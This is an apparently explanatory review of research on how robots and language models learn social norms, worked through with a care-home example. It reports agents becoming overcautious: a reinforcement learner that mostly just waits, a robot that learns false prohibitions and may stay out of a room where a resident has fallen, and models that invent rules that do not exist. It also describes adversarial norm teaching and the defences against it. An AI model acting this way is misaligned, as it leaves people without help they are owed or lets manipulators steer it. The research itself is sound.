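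Plain language can express every property on Malle and colleagues' list, including who demands what and how strongly, but the sample constitutions leave most of these properties out. All 18 rules in one of them begin with "I should", whether they concern human safety or a professional demeanour. A care home could instead use Malle's ten words, so that serving people with walking frames first is "expected" and asking before touching someone is "required". His studies show that people rank these words in much the same order, but he did not test whether models do.

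The main weakness of plain language is that a sentence has no fixed meaning to the model. Nobody can prove that two English rules never conflict, and NormGym showed that a model can break a norm it has been given in correct English. The robot also has to match the text to what its cameras show, and *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models tended to do worse on images and video than on text.

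The formats can work together. A care home could keep a record for each norm with its type, context, strength, prevalence and evidence, and generate an English sentence from the record for the model. The few rules about falls, fire and medicine could also exist as SLEEC rules, so that software can check them for clashes and block a forbidden action. It would be excessive to do this for biscuits, but the snack norm is short enough to write in every format:

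| Format | The norm "people with walking frames get their snacks first" | What the format adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | snack round → O(frames first) | type of norm | strength, evidence; goes wrong after violations |
| Relation with degrees | D(frames first, snack round) = 0.89 | strength; a direct link to context | evidence, prevalence |
| Belief interval | O(frames first) in a snack round, 0.43 to 0.71 | how much evidence there is, and for which side | strength, prevalence |
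| Temporal logic | serve nobody else until everyone with a frame has a snack or has declined | order and duration | the "ought", and who demands it |
| Institution | before((server, serves, frame user), (server, serves, other resident)) | roles that carry over to another home | strength, people with two roles |
| SLEEC rule | when the snack round starts, then serve frame users, unless none are present, then serve the others | exceptions, time limits, automatic checks | strength, what the community does |
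| Constitution | "I should serve residents who use walking frames before anyone else." | anything that English can express | a fixed meaning, proof that rules don't clash |

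## Learning norms by watching people and their disapproval

Whichever format the care home chooses for its snack norm, the robot must first learn that the norm exists. Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into four kinds. One is explicit instruction, which they think is rare in everyday life. Anyone present can observe the other three: what people do, what they lose or others gain as a result, and how others react.

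### What there is to see

Behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of norms. A newcomer to a cafeteria looks at whether other people clear their own dishes, and Malle and colleagues report that children infer norms in this way from the age of two or three. A robot that watches people can mainly estimate how common a behaviour is. If nineteen out of twenty residents line up behind the trolley, it can infer that lining up is at least common.

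Watching reveals much less about prohibitions, because there is usually nothing to see when people obey one. The robot could spend a month in the common room without seeing a resident open the medicine cabinet, but it would have seen the same thing if opening the cabinet were allowed and no resident had wanted anything from it. The robot may never see anyone juggle there either, even if juggling is allowed.

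A common habit can also look like a norm, as with the bathers who all eat ice cream. Malle and colleagues suggest looking at how uniform the behaviour is, since people wait in line in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. This is a fairly weak clue, since residents may all sit facing the television just because the chairs are arranged that way.

A robot can learn more from who gains and who loses by a behaviour. Everyone would rather have a biscuit now than in five minutes, so people who wait are giving something up, and a norm would explain why. Behaviour that helps others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. A rare act that visibly harms someone suggests that a prohibition has been broken. But to use this evidence, the robot has to know what people want and what else they could have done. A lonely resident may enjoy the line because the others talk to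 her there. Another may give her biscuit to her neighbour every day, although nobody demands it. In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that no existing algorithm could use this kind of evidence.

Disapproval is the clearest evidence of the three. If a resident tells someone off for pushing in, the offender and the bystanders learn that it is wrong, and her tone gives some idea of how wrong. The drawback is that somebody has to break the norm first.

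Approval does not supply the missing information, because people seldom praise ordinary compliance and mostly save praise for someone who does more than the norm requires. A robot that relied on thanks could therefore mistake favours for duties and overlook its actual duties. Residents might thank it warmly for carrying a handbag, which nobody expects of it, and say nothing when it brings their tablets on time.

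### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to rewards. It looks for a reward function R under which the observed people were already acting as well as possible. In symbols, the people's policy π* must satisfy

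E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π*] ≥ E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π] for every other policy π,

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the action taken in it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot then trains on R in the ordinary way. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) credits the method to Ng and Russell and spells out its assumption, which is that people have values inside them that a program can extract in the form of a reward.

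Many reward functions satisfy this inequality, including one that assigns zero to everything, since all policies are then equally good. An algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among them, and the inequality doesn't distinguish what people want from what they must do. The residents may dislike waiting but dislike being glared at even more, or they may enjoy standing behind people with walking frames. Both explanations fit an afternoon at the trolley, but they predict different behaviour when, for example, the other residents are away and nobody would mind who goes first. A robot that had learned the second explanation would still look for someone with a walking frame to stand behind.

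Malle and colleagues note that, without additions, the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community, and mixes up norms that apply to different people. A program using it to learn from a classroom would classify the teacher as breaking the norms for doing things that the students don't do. In the care home, a robot might treat a nurse who opens the medicine cabinet as an offender or, worse, as someone to imitate.

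Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that simple models of behaviour also leave out how norms depend on time and on what would have happened otherwise. For example, whether the robot may serve the next resident depends on whom it has already served. A reward for the present situation can capture this only if the description of that situation records who has had a snack, which the designer has to think of including. Arnold and colleagues want a hybrid system that also represents norms explicitly. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes later work in this direction, in which agents learn explicit norms from demonstrations, partly because learned reward functions are hard to interpret.

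These objections apply to the method in its plain form. If the reward can depend on who a person is, who is watching and what happens to people who push in, the method can in principle distinguish people who queue to avoid disapproval from people who queue because they like it. Researchers have also added other evidence, as in *MORAL* (2022), where the method learns first from expert demonstrations and then from answers about which of two behaviours is preferable. Li and colleagues mention another variant, close to the idea behind the next approach, in which the program looks for hidden constraints that the people it observes are respecting.

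### Norms as constraints that people share

People in the same place want different things, but its norms apply to all of them. If one person walks the length of a cafeteria to return a tray, she may just be tidy. If ten people with different tastes and plans all do it, a shared norm is a better explanation than ten separate quirks. Tan and Ong (2019) propose in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* that ordinary people reason this way, and that Bayes' rule describes their reasoning.

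The researchers tested the proposal on 200 people recruited online in the United States. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or keeps quiet. In the other story, someone drops a piece of paper in the street. Some participants estimated how likely each action would be with and without the norm, and with and without the desire to act. The researchers put these estimates into their models and compared the results with what other participants inferred from the behaviour.

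Participants' belief in the norm fell when Bailey left the tray and rose again if Casey objected. The model in which norms affect both desires and actions correlated with participants' answers at 0.94 on average over the two stories, only slightly better than two simpler models, at 0.93 and 0.91. For the tray story, a model without any norm did as well as the full one, at 0.944. The participants' direct estimates are better evidence. They thought Bailey was more likely to return the tray if there was a norm, whether or not Bailey wanted to. Many participants were also sure of the norm before they saw anyone act, so the study shows little about how people learn an unfamiliar one.

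The calculation itself is short. Suppose the new robot gives a queueing norm a prior probability of 0.2, which is its probability before any evidence. If the norm exists, each person queues with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, people please themselves, and each queues with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation with the norm ÷ probability without it)

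The prior odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and each person who queues multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. After four people the odds are 0.25 × 1.9⁴ ≈ 3.26, which is a probability of about 0.77.

A fifth person pushes in, and another resident scolds him. If the norm exists, people rarely push in (0.05) but are usually scolded when they do (0.8), so the episode has a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If it doesn't, people often push in (0.5) but are hardly ever scolded (0.02), which gives 0.01. The episode is four times as likely if the norm exists, so the odds that it does rise to about 13 to 1, a probability of about 0.93.

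| What the robot sees | Probability with the norm | Probability without it | Belief in the norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.20 |
| One person queues | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| A second queues | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| A third queues | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| A fourth queues | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| A fifth pushes in | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *Either* someone scolds him | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
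| *or* nobody reacts | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The belief drops and recovers as it did among Tan and Ong's participants. The last two rows show that the same act can move the belief close to certainty in either direction, depending on the reaction.

The probability that people would act a certain way without the norm depends on the action's advantages and disadvantages. If the corridor were so narrow that people would queue anyway with probability 0.9, the same four people would raise the robot's belief in the norm only from 0.20 to 0.24. The method can also learn from actions people don't take, though slowly. Suppose one passer-by in a hundred would open the medicine cabinet if it were allowed, and one in a thousand if it were forbidden. About 280 people would have to walk past without opening it before the robot had as much evidence as it got from the four people in the original queue example.

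These numbers are invented, and a robot would need a source for real ones. The multiplication also assumes that each person decides independently. If three of the four people were only keeping the fourth company, the robot would be counting one decision four times.

### Watching a whole system of norms

A real community has many norms at once, and the robot doesn't know in advance which ones to consider. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, extended the approach to this case in a simulated world. Its inhabitants collect apples, keep a river clean so that the apples grow back, and have their own territories. Three experienced agents, each with a different role, followed five norms. A newcomer with a list of 68 candidate norms, including the five real ones, watched them for 300 steps, during which no agent punished another.

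For each candidate norm, the newcomer calculated how the others would plan if they pursued their own interests under that norm, and raised its belief in the norm if they acted that way. This method uses some of the evidence that earlier algorithms ignored about what agents give up to follow a norm. If an agent walks past an apple it could have eaten, the observer has a reason to suspect a prohibition. An observer can therefore detect prohibitions that people obey, provided it knows what they would otherwise have done.

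The newcomer learned most of the norms within the 300 steps, while learning by reward and punishment had taken millions of steps in comparable work. But it ended with a confidence of only 0.4 that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the duty did not exist. A care-home robot could make the same mistake about a duty to answer every call bell within two minutes if the staff are too busy to do it.

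The newcomer also learned many norms that did not exist. By the end it was at least 95% sure of 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it was that sure of were real. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so more watching made the problem worse. Some of the false norms were what Oldenburg and Tan call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. For instance, the cleaner never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when it is that dirty. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. The method judges each candidate separately, so evidence for a rule about a river that is 30% dirty can also count as evidence for a similar rule about 40%.

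In a care home, a robot that learns false prohibitions would mostly be too cautious. This is tolerable when the prohibition concerns biscuits. It is more serious if the robot has never seen anyone enter a bedroom at three in the morning, concludes that it mustn't, and so stays out when a resident falls.

Oldenburg and Tan also replaced the agents one after another, so that each newcomer had to learn from those still there. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties tied to roles died out even when agents lived for 600. Newcomers can learn a general prohibition from everyone, but a role's duties only from the one or two agents in that role. The agents were also trying out norms they weren't sure of and dropping tasks halfway, which gave the others less to learn from. In a further experiment, three agents that started without any norms settled on a shared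 set, many of which had no useful function. People with several robots at home might therefore want them to learn from the residents and not from one another.

### A robot that learned what belongs to whom

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early attempt to teach a physical robot about ownership. The system lets Baxter, a two-armed robot, learn which objects it may pick up, collect or throw away. A care-home robot that clears tables needs to know the same about spectacles and half-finished crosswords.

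If a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone objects that it is Casey's, the robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. One system stores these separately, as a probability of ownership, a permission for one object and a general rule. The rules are explicit. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that the robot may not throw away anything that has an owner.

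To learn a rule from examples, the system starts with a blanket ban on the action and adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden objects and as few of the permitted ones as possible. When a person forbids something the current rules allow, the object may have an owner the robot had not identified, or there may be a rule it has not yet learned. As a rule of thumb, the system looks for new rules if more than 10% of the instructions so far conflict with its current ones, and otherwise revises its estimate of who owns the object.

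The measurements come from simulations with 20 coloured blocks, three people and three rules. When the system received the correct permission for every block and knew the owners, its rules classified 99.5% of cases correctly. When it received permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, the figure was 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything is allowed. In a second test, the system had to clear every block it was allowed to, and the simulated people corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, both when throwing blocks away and when collecting them. A system that couldn't learn would have made 15 when throwing them away and 8.75 when collecting them.

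Tan and colleagues show three demonstrations with the physical robot on video. In one, a user stops Baxter from throwing away a red object by telling it that the object is his. Baxter then leaves his other red objects alone. When a second person asks it to throw one of them away, it refuses and apologises, but when she claims that the object is hers alone, it throws the object away. Accepting such claims would be a bad policy in a home where residents sometimes mistake one another's belongings for their own. The system also learns only which of its own actions are forbidden, and only from what people tell it and how they correct it. It does not watch how they treat each other's things.

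### Learning from sanctions

Baxter treats a reprimand as a message with content. Reinforcement learning can treat it simply as a negative reward, which makes the robot less likely to repeat whatever it was doing. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a group of simulated agents. Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The classifier learns from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, whether or not it did. The agent gets a small extra reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier marks as disapproved, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

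The record counts the absence of punishment as approval, which is useful because people rarely give praise. This would be less reliable in a care home, where a resident may say nothing because she is polite, asleep or a little afraid of the robot.

In one of the simulated worlds, berries grow faster if everyone plants the same colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were better at agreeing on a colour and collected more reward overall. But if enough agents happened to plant blue early on, the group could settle on blue, which none of them preferred.

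Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze the classifier after 50 million steps because the group's gains soon decayed without the freeze in the world where they tested this. They aren't certain why. One explanation is that once everybody obeys a norm, the classifier gets no new examples of violations, so it loses the ability to recognize them and stops recommending punishment. The violations then return. A frozen classifier avoids this problem but can't adapt when the community's norms change.

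The agents also learned less well when they could use only the sanctions they saw themselves. A care-home robot would normally have to learn this way, since no home keeps a record of people's disapproval and few residents would want one.

A more basic objection is that this kind of learning works by trial and error. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, point out that an exploring robot is not necessarily pursuing any goal, so its behaviour may be dangerous or at least look strange. The reinforcement learners that Li and colleagues trained began by choosing every action at random. From step 300,000 until training ended at one million steps, they still chose one action in twenty at random. On a medicine round, a robot learning this way could leave tablets in the wrong room to find out whether people disapprove.

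The robot could practise in a simulated care home instead, but Malle and colleagues suspect that building a realistic one may be as hard as building the norms into the robot. Tomic and colleagues generate the rewards automatically from norms that people have already written down, so the robot only has to learn how to comply with them. *HAVA* (Varys, 2025) combines written rules with norms that a network has learned. The agent's record of compliance becomes its "reputation", which determines how much its ordinary rewards count.

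Even where mistakes are harmless, punishment can teach a robot to avoid offending people by doing nothing. When Li and colleagues left out the penalties for violations and collisions, one of their reinforcement learners finished all its errands on the floor plan where it had trained, but it did so without breaking the norm in only 6.7% of test rounds. With the penalties, it finished its errands without breaking the norm in 8.0% of rounds, and its errand-completion score fell to 10.7%. It spent more than half of its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the rounds it did nothing but wait.

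### NormGym

NormGym is the most direct test of whether current models can learn norms by watching. Each simulated community has six to ten agents on a grid laid out as one of ten places, such as a café, a library or a pharmacy. The communities follow 50 hidden norms of four kinds. Some restrict where agents may go, such as a ban on leaving by the left door. Others restrict how agents move, such as allowing movement only on even-numbered turns. A third group sets the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag. The rest allocate space, for example by giving each shirt colour its own exit. The norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from its training.

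The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. It sees everyone's moves, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks the norm. At each step it chooses an action and updates a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. The statement is then fixed, and the newcomer runs errands in three new rounds in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. An errand has two parts, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. Li and colleagues arranged the test rounds so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, which rules out success by luck. Joint success requires completing both parts of the errand without breaking the norm.

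| Newcomer | Errands in the café (half credit for one part) | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open-weight models | 3.0% to 49.7% | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 4.0% |
| Two reinforcement learners | 10.7% and 16.0% | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% each |
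| Best human performance per norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when given the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The large models could do the errands, and the last row suggests that the hard part was working out the norm. An average person would presumably score lower than the human figure, because fifty participants tried two norms each from a set of 25 and the researchers kept the best result for each norm. They did this because they only wanted to show that the task was possible. The models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.7% on queues but 30.3% on allocation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8% on queues and 48.5% on allocation.

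The most important finding for robots is that the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Even after seeing 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, it kept its belief until it was penalised for a move of its own. In the Bayesian example above, a single violation that nobody minded was enough to lower the belief from 0.77 to 0.06. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

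The set-up may explain part of the difference. The prompt described the newcomer's own penalties in words, and the record of recent steps noted whether the newcomer had been penalised. Penalties for others were less prominent, but the models had that information and made little use of it. Their beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it. A care-home robot that learned this way would have to offend residents to learn their norms.

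The models also invented norms, much as Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer did. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules where only one existed. According to a language model grader, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid.

Li and colleagues tried to train the skill directly by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms. They tested it on the other 17. The model became much better at the exercises it had practised. Its accuracy at judging whether another agent's move broke a norm, for example, rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But even the best of four training methods, which combined practice in judging others with practice in choosing actions, raised joint success in the full test only from 0% to 13.7%, or seven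 rounds out of 51. After training, the model still hardly changed its beliefs in response to what others did. A larger model might benefit more.

NormGym is easier than a care home in some ways. One norm applies at a time and never changes, every violation is marked immediately and clearly, and the other agents follow a script. In a care home, a resident may frown an hour after the violation, or frown because her hip hurts. NormGym is harder in another way, because a model in a real home could use what it already knows about old people, queues and politeness. Stronger models have also appeared since the test, so the best score is probably higher now. The models' weak response to other people's behaviour is the result that most needs retesting on these stronger models.

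Malle and colleagues recommend that designers give a robot a starting set of norms for its role and let it revise them through experience. In Bayesian terms, the designers would be choosing better priors. If the robot had started with a prior of 0.8 for the queueing norm, the same four people would have raised it to 0.98. The starting set matters most for the medicine cabinet, because the robot learns that prohibition very slowly by watching, and can learn it from disapproval only after somebody has opened the door.

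## Learning norms by being taught

A nurse can teach the robot never to open the medicine cabinet by telling it so. This takes a few seconds, far less time than the robot would need to learn the rule by watching.

*When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) describes two main ways people teach. They can instruct the learner by telling it what to do, or evaluate it by judging what it did. "Knock before you go in" is an instruction, and "that was rude" is an evaluation. To instruct, the teacher has to know the right action. She can evaluate without knowing it, but then the learner has to work out what it should have done instead. Evaluation also requires the learner to act or propose an action first.

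### One learner for both kinds of teaching

Many learning algorithms accept only one kind of teaching. Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, combine the two by treating the norms of a context as a reward function. The same group explains the mechanics in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022):

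1. The robot describes each situation by its features, such as the type of room, and gives each feature a weight. The weights determine the reward.
2. It plans with these rewards and calculates how valuable each possible action is.
3. It turns the values into probabilities. π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and it is higher for more valuable actions but never zero.
4. Whenever the teacher responds, the robot adjusts the weights and plans again.

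When the teacher gives an instruction, the robot adjusts the weights to reduce −log π(a|s), where a is the action the teacher named. This makes the action more probable. When the teacher instead gives a score f to an action a that the robot took, the robot reduces −f × log π(a|s). A positive score makes the action more probable, a negative score makes it less probable, and a score of zero changes nothing. A score of +1 has the same effect as an instruction naming that action.

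Suppose the robot can bring a resident her tea through the corridor, the kitchen or another resident's bedroom, and has no preference yet, so it chooses each route with probability ⅓. For simplicity, suppose also that each route's value equals the weight of the room it goes through, and that the robot makes one adjustment with step size 1. If a care assistant tells it to take the corridor, the corridor's weight rises by 1 − ⅓ = ⅔ and the other two fall by ⅓ each. If the robot goes through the bedroom and receives a score of −1, the bedroom's weight falls by ⅔ and the other two rise by ⅓ each.

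| | Corridor | Kitchen | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any teaching | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the instruction "take the corridor" | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After a score of −1 for the bedroom | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

With this score, the robot treats the kitchen and the corridor as equally acceptable routes, which is a problem if the kitchen is also off limits.

Hsiung and colleagues tested the robot with simulated teachers on a grid of 50 cells, where it had to reach a goal without entering cells of prohibited colours. Some teachers scored the robot's behaviour as a whole, including its long-term consequences, but the robot interpreted each score as a judgement of its latest move. Depending on how much weight it gave to the future, it either reached the goal but broke many norms, or broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. The robot did much better with teachers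 who judged only its latest move. In the care home, if an assistant shouted "you've been useless all morning" just as the robot knocked on a door, the robot would learn not to knock.

Teachers who mixed the two methods also did well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation helped the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed the best compromise, though the exact split made only a modest difference. Rosen and colleagues improved speed and performance by letting teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on each step through a room.

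As with other learned reward functions, the low number for bedrooms doesn't show whether everyone in the home objects to the shortcut or only the assistant who gave the score. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree about norms and suggest the robot could ask them to resolve the disagreement.

### How people teach when they have the choice

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Participants could either instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Unlike the simulated teachers, who mixed the two methods at random, participants chose between them based on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made so far.

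A teacher's choice of method therefore contains information about how well she thinks the robot is doing, but the algorithm above doesn't use it. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) discusses a similar problem in other systems, which often allow only one type of feedback or treat variation in people's feedback as noise.

Teaching a robot also affects how much the teacher trusts it. For *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (2024), Chi and Malle randomly assigned participants to teach a virtual healthcare robot interactively or only supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none, and participants reported how much they trusted it along the way. The interactive teachers lost less trust in the robot after its early mistakes than the supervisors did. They also came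 to trust it more on additional tasks and took more of the credit for its improvement. These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants staff to be patient with a robot in its first weeks. But the researchers controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers presumably took credit for progress that would have happened without them. If both groups saw the same improvement, the teachers' extra trust also can't have come from the robot performing better. It may only have corrected an overreaction to the early mistakes, or it may have been overtrust. A care home would be wise to let someone who didn't help teach the robot decide whether it is ready for the medicine round.

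Two later works suggest that people's involvement in teaching matters less than what the robot does. Brown University's list of the group's publications includes a 2025 paper by Chi and Malle titled *Teaching Methods Shape Expectations, but Performance Determines Human Trust in Robot Learners*. Tarakli (2026) reports in a doctoral thesis on teachable robots that people who were more deeply involved in teaching felt more invested, but their opinion of the robot depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour.

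People have also taught physical robots social behaviour. *LEADOR* (2021) describes a study in which a teacher selected actions for NAO, a small humanoid robot, during a game while the robot made suggestions. When the robot later acted alone, it chose actions about as often as the teacher had and had learned some of the timing between events and responses. Tarakli's thesis proposes a system for interpreting the varied spoken feedback that children give a robot. Such feedback is closer to what residents would offer than a score from −2 to 2.

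### What "you should knock" tells a hearer

If a care assistant tells a robot "you should knock", the robot can store a rule about knocking, along with who said it, rather than just becoming more likely to knock. Philosophers call such statements normative testimony. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that converts them into records with four entries: a behaviour, a context, an evaluation and a prevalence.

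The wording determines which entry the system fills in. "Should", "must" and a bare command such as "knock" mean the behaviour is obligatory, "can" and "may" mean it is optional, and "don't" means it is impermissible. "People often knock" gives only the prevalence. An assistant could tell the robot "you should knock" and "people rarely knock" without contradicting herself, and the robot would record both what she demands and what usually happens. The system does not record that "must" is stronger than "should".

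In a test, the system recognised all 100 sentences that stated a norm and wrongly found norms in four of the 135 that did not. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Olson and Forbus wrote or simplified many of the sentences themselves, so the results mainly show that the mechanism works. Language models can now interpret far more varied speech.

When the assistant says "You should knock," she gives the robot direct evidence only about herself. Even for her own views, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, insist on separating what someone says from what she believes. The assistant may have an exception in mind that she didn't mention, or she may be saying it because her manager is standing behind her. Her statement is weaker evidence about the community, because she might be the only person on the floor who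 cares about knocking. To learn the home's norm, the robot has to hear from several people and combine what they say.

Olson and Forbus use Dempster-Shafer theory to combine testimony. The system assigns a mass of 0.9 to the claim in each statement and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because it treats no speaker as fully reliable. In their example, a bus driver and a sign say that one may eat on the bus, two friends say that one should not, and a stranger says that one should. The resulting intervals for "optional" and "impermissible" are both about 0.47 to 0.48. The system adopts a belief only if the interval's midpoint is at least 0.9, so it adopts neither.

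The intervals are narrow even though the speakers disagree. Multiplying out the five statements puts about 99.8% of the mass on contradictions, and the system discards that mass. As with the snack line, the robot would have to record it to detect the dispute.

The system also records every sentence as new evidence, even when one person repeats herself. One resident who says "don't knock" three times would raise the system's belief in her rule to 0.999, the same as three residents who say it once each. A robot in a care home should count people rather than sentences, perhaps using only each person's latest statement.

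### Teachers who change their minds

Pooling testimony is the wrong method when the question concerns one person's wishes. A resident decides who may hear about her medicines, and the opinions of the other residents don't matter. Strictly speaking, her wishes are not a social norm, although there is a norm that others respect them. She may also revise them as her circumstances change. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus give rules for this case, which start from a default. For sensitive acts, such as sharing private information, the robot assumes that whatever she hasn't permitted is forbidden. For harmless ones, such as sitting down, it assumes the reverse. With the cautious default, the rules work as follows:

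| What the resident has said | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| "Don't discuss my health", and later "You may tell my daughter what tablets I take" | tell her daughter about the tablets, and nothing else |
| The same two statements in the opposite order | discuss nothing |
| "You may discuss my health" and "Don't tell my daughter what tablets I take", in either order | discuss her health, but not the tablets with her daughter |
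| "You may discuss my health" and "Don't upset my husband", in either order | discuss her health unless doing so would upset her husband |

Olson and colleagues built these rules into a chatbot, SocialBot, and tested it on 1,536 synthetic dialogues in which one user stated likes, dislikes and privacy rules and another asked about them. SocialBot answered every question correctly, but the dialogues covered only one action, sharing preferences, and used simple sentences. The researchers also point out that the method can't weigh several people's norms against one another.

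The second row of the table could cause trouble. A resident who says "don't discuss my health" after a nosy visitor leaves may not mean to include her daughter, to whom she gave permission months earlier. Under the rules, the robot stays silent when in doubt, which protects the resident's privacy but is a poor result if her daughter is the one who notices dangerous combinations of tablets. Here the robot should ask, "Does that include your daughter?"

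### A starting list that the community corrects

Neither designers nor staff can supply all the norms alone. Designers don't know the customs of a particular home, and staff can't teach a robot that knows nothing while they look after forty people. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, therefore propose to divide the work into stages:

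1. Researchers define the robot's role and community, and collect norms for each context from surveys. For a nurse's assistant, they would also use training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. The result is a starting norm base.
2. A program without a body plays a "norm learning game". It receives a context and proposes actions, and people give feedback that refines the list.
3. The robot practises in virtual reality, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone.
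4. Once it proves reliable, the robot starts work, and the people around it continue to correct its norms.

In one of the group's surveys, 80 people recruited online saw pictures of scenes such as a library and a restaurant. They had a minute per scene to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. Among the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight scenes, 70 of the 80 prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Since prohibitions apply across settings more often, designers can probably write many of them in advance and leave the prescriptions for each room to the household.

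People gave about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. A designer who only asks nurses how things work may never hear about the cabinet, so the designer should ask specifically what the robot must not do.

The four-stage proposal is still a plan, with some early studies of its first stage. The 2020 paper does not show a robot that has completed all four stages. The last stage is the most vulnerable to misuse, because anyone who can correct the robot's norms can also teach it bad ones.

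### Bad, vague and busy teachers

If a visitor repeatedly told a robot that residents like being shoved, a system that only pools testimony would eventually accept the claim. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, protect their learner with five principles that no teaching can override. It must not harm others, treat them unfairly, restrict their freedom or hinder their access to resources, and it must help them. If the learner can infer from its general knowledge that an action falls under a principle, it ignores testimony to the contrary. For example, kicking a dog harms the dog, so the learner rejects the action however often people recommend it.

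To test this, Olson and Forbus reversed the labels on 133 examples of bad behaviour from studies of moral development. In this "Inverted World", teachers said that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were obligatory. The learner with the principles still judged moral cases correctly and adopted the odd table manners, as it should. The test was rather favourable to it, since they added missing concepts to its knowledge by hand and relabelled examples to fit the principles where earlier studies disagreed about whether they were moral or conventional.

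This protection can fail if the robot has its facts wrong. Without changing the moral rules, a malicious visitor could tell it that a resident's heart tablets are sweets. Principles this broad can also forbid too much. They could rule out locking a medicine cabinet, because that hinders access to a resource, or refusing to open the front door at night for a confused resident, because that restricts her freedom. The home would have to add exceptions and decide who may add them. It should at least let only identified staff change the rules about medicine, though any resident could correct the robot on minor matters such as biscuits.

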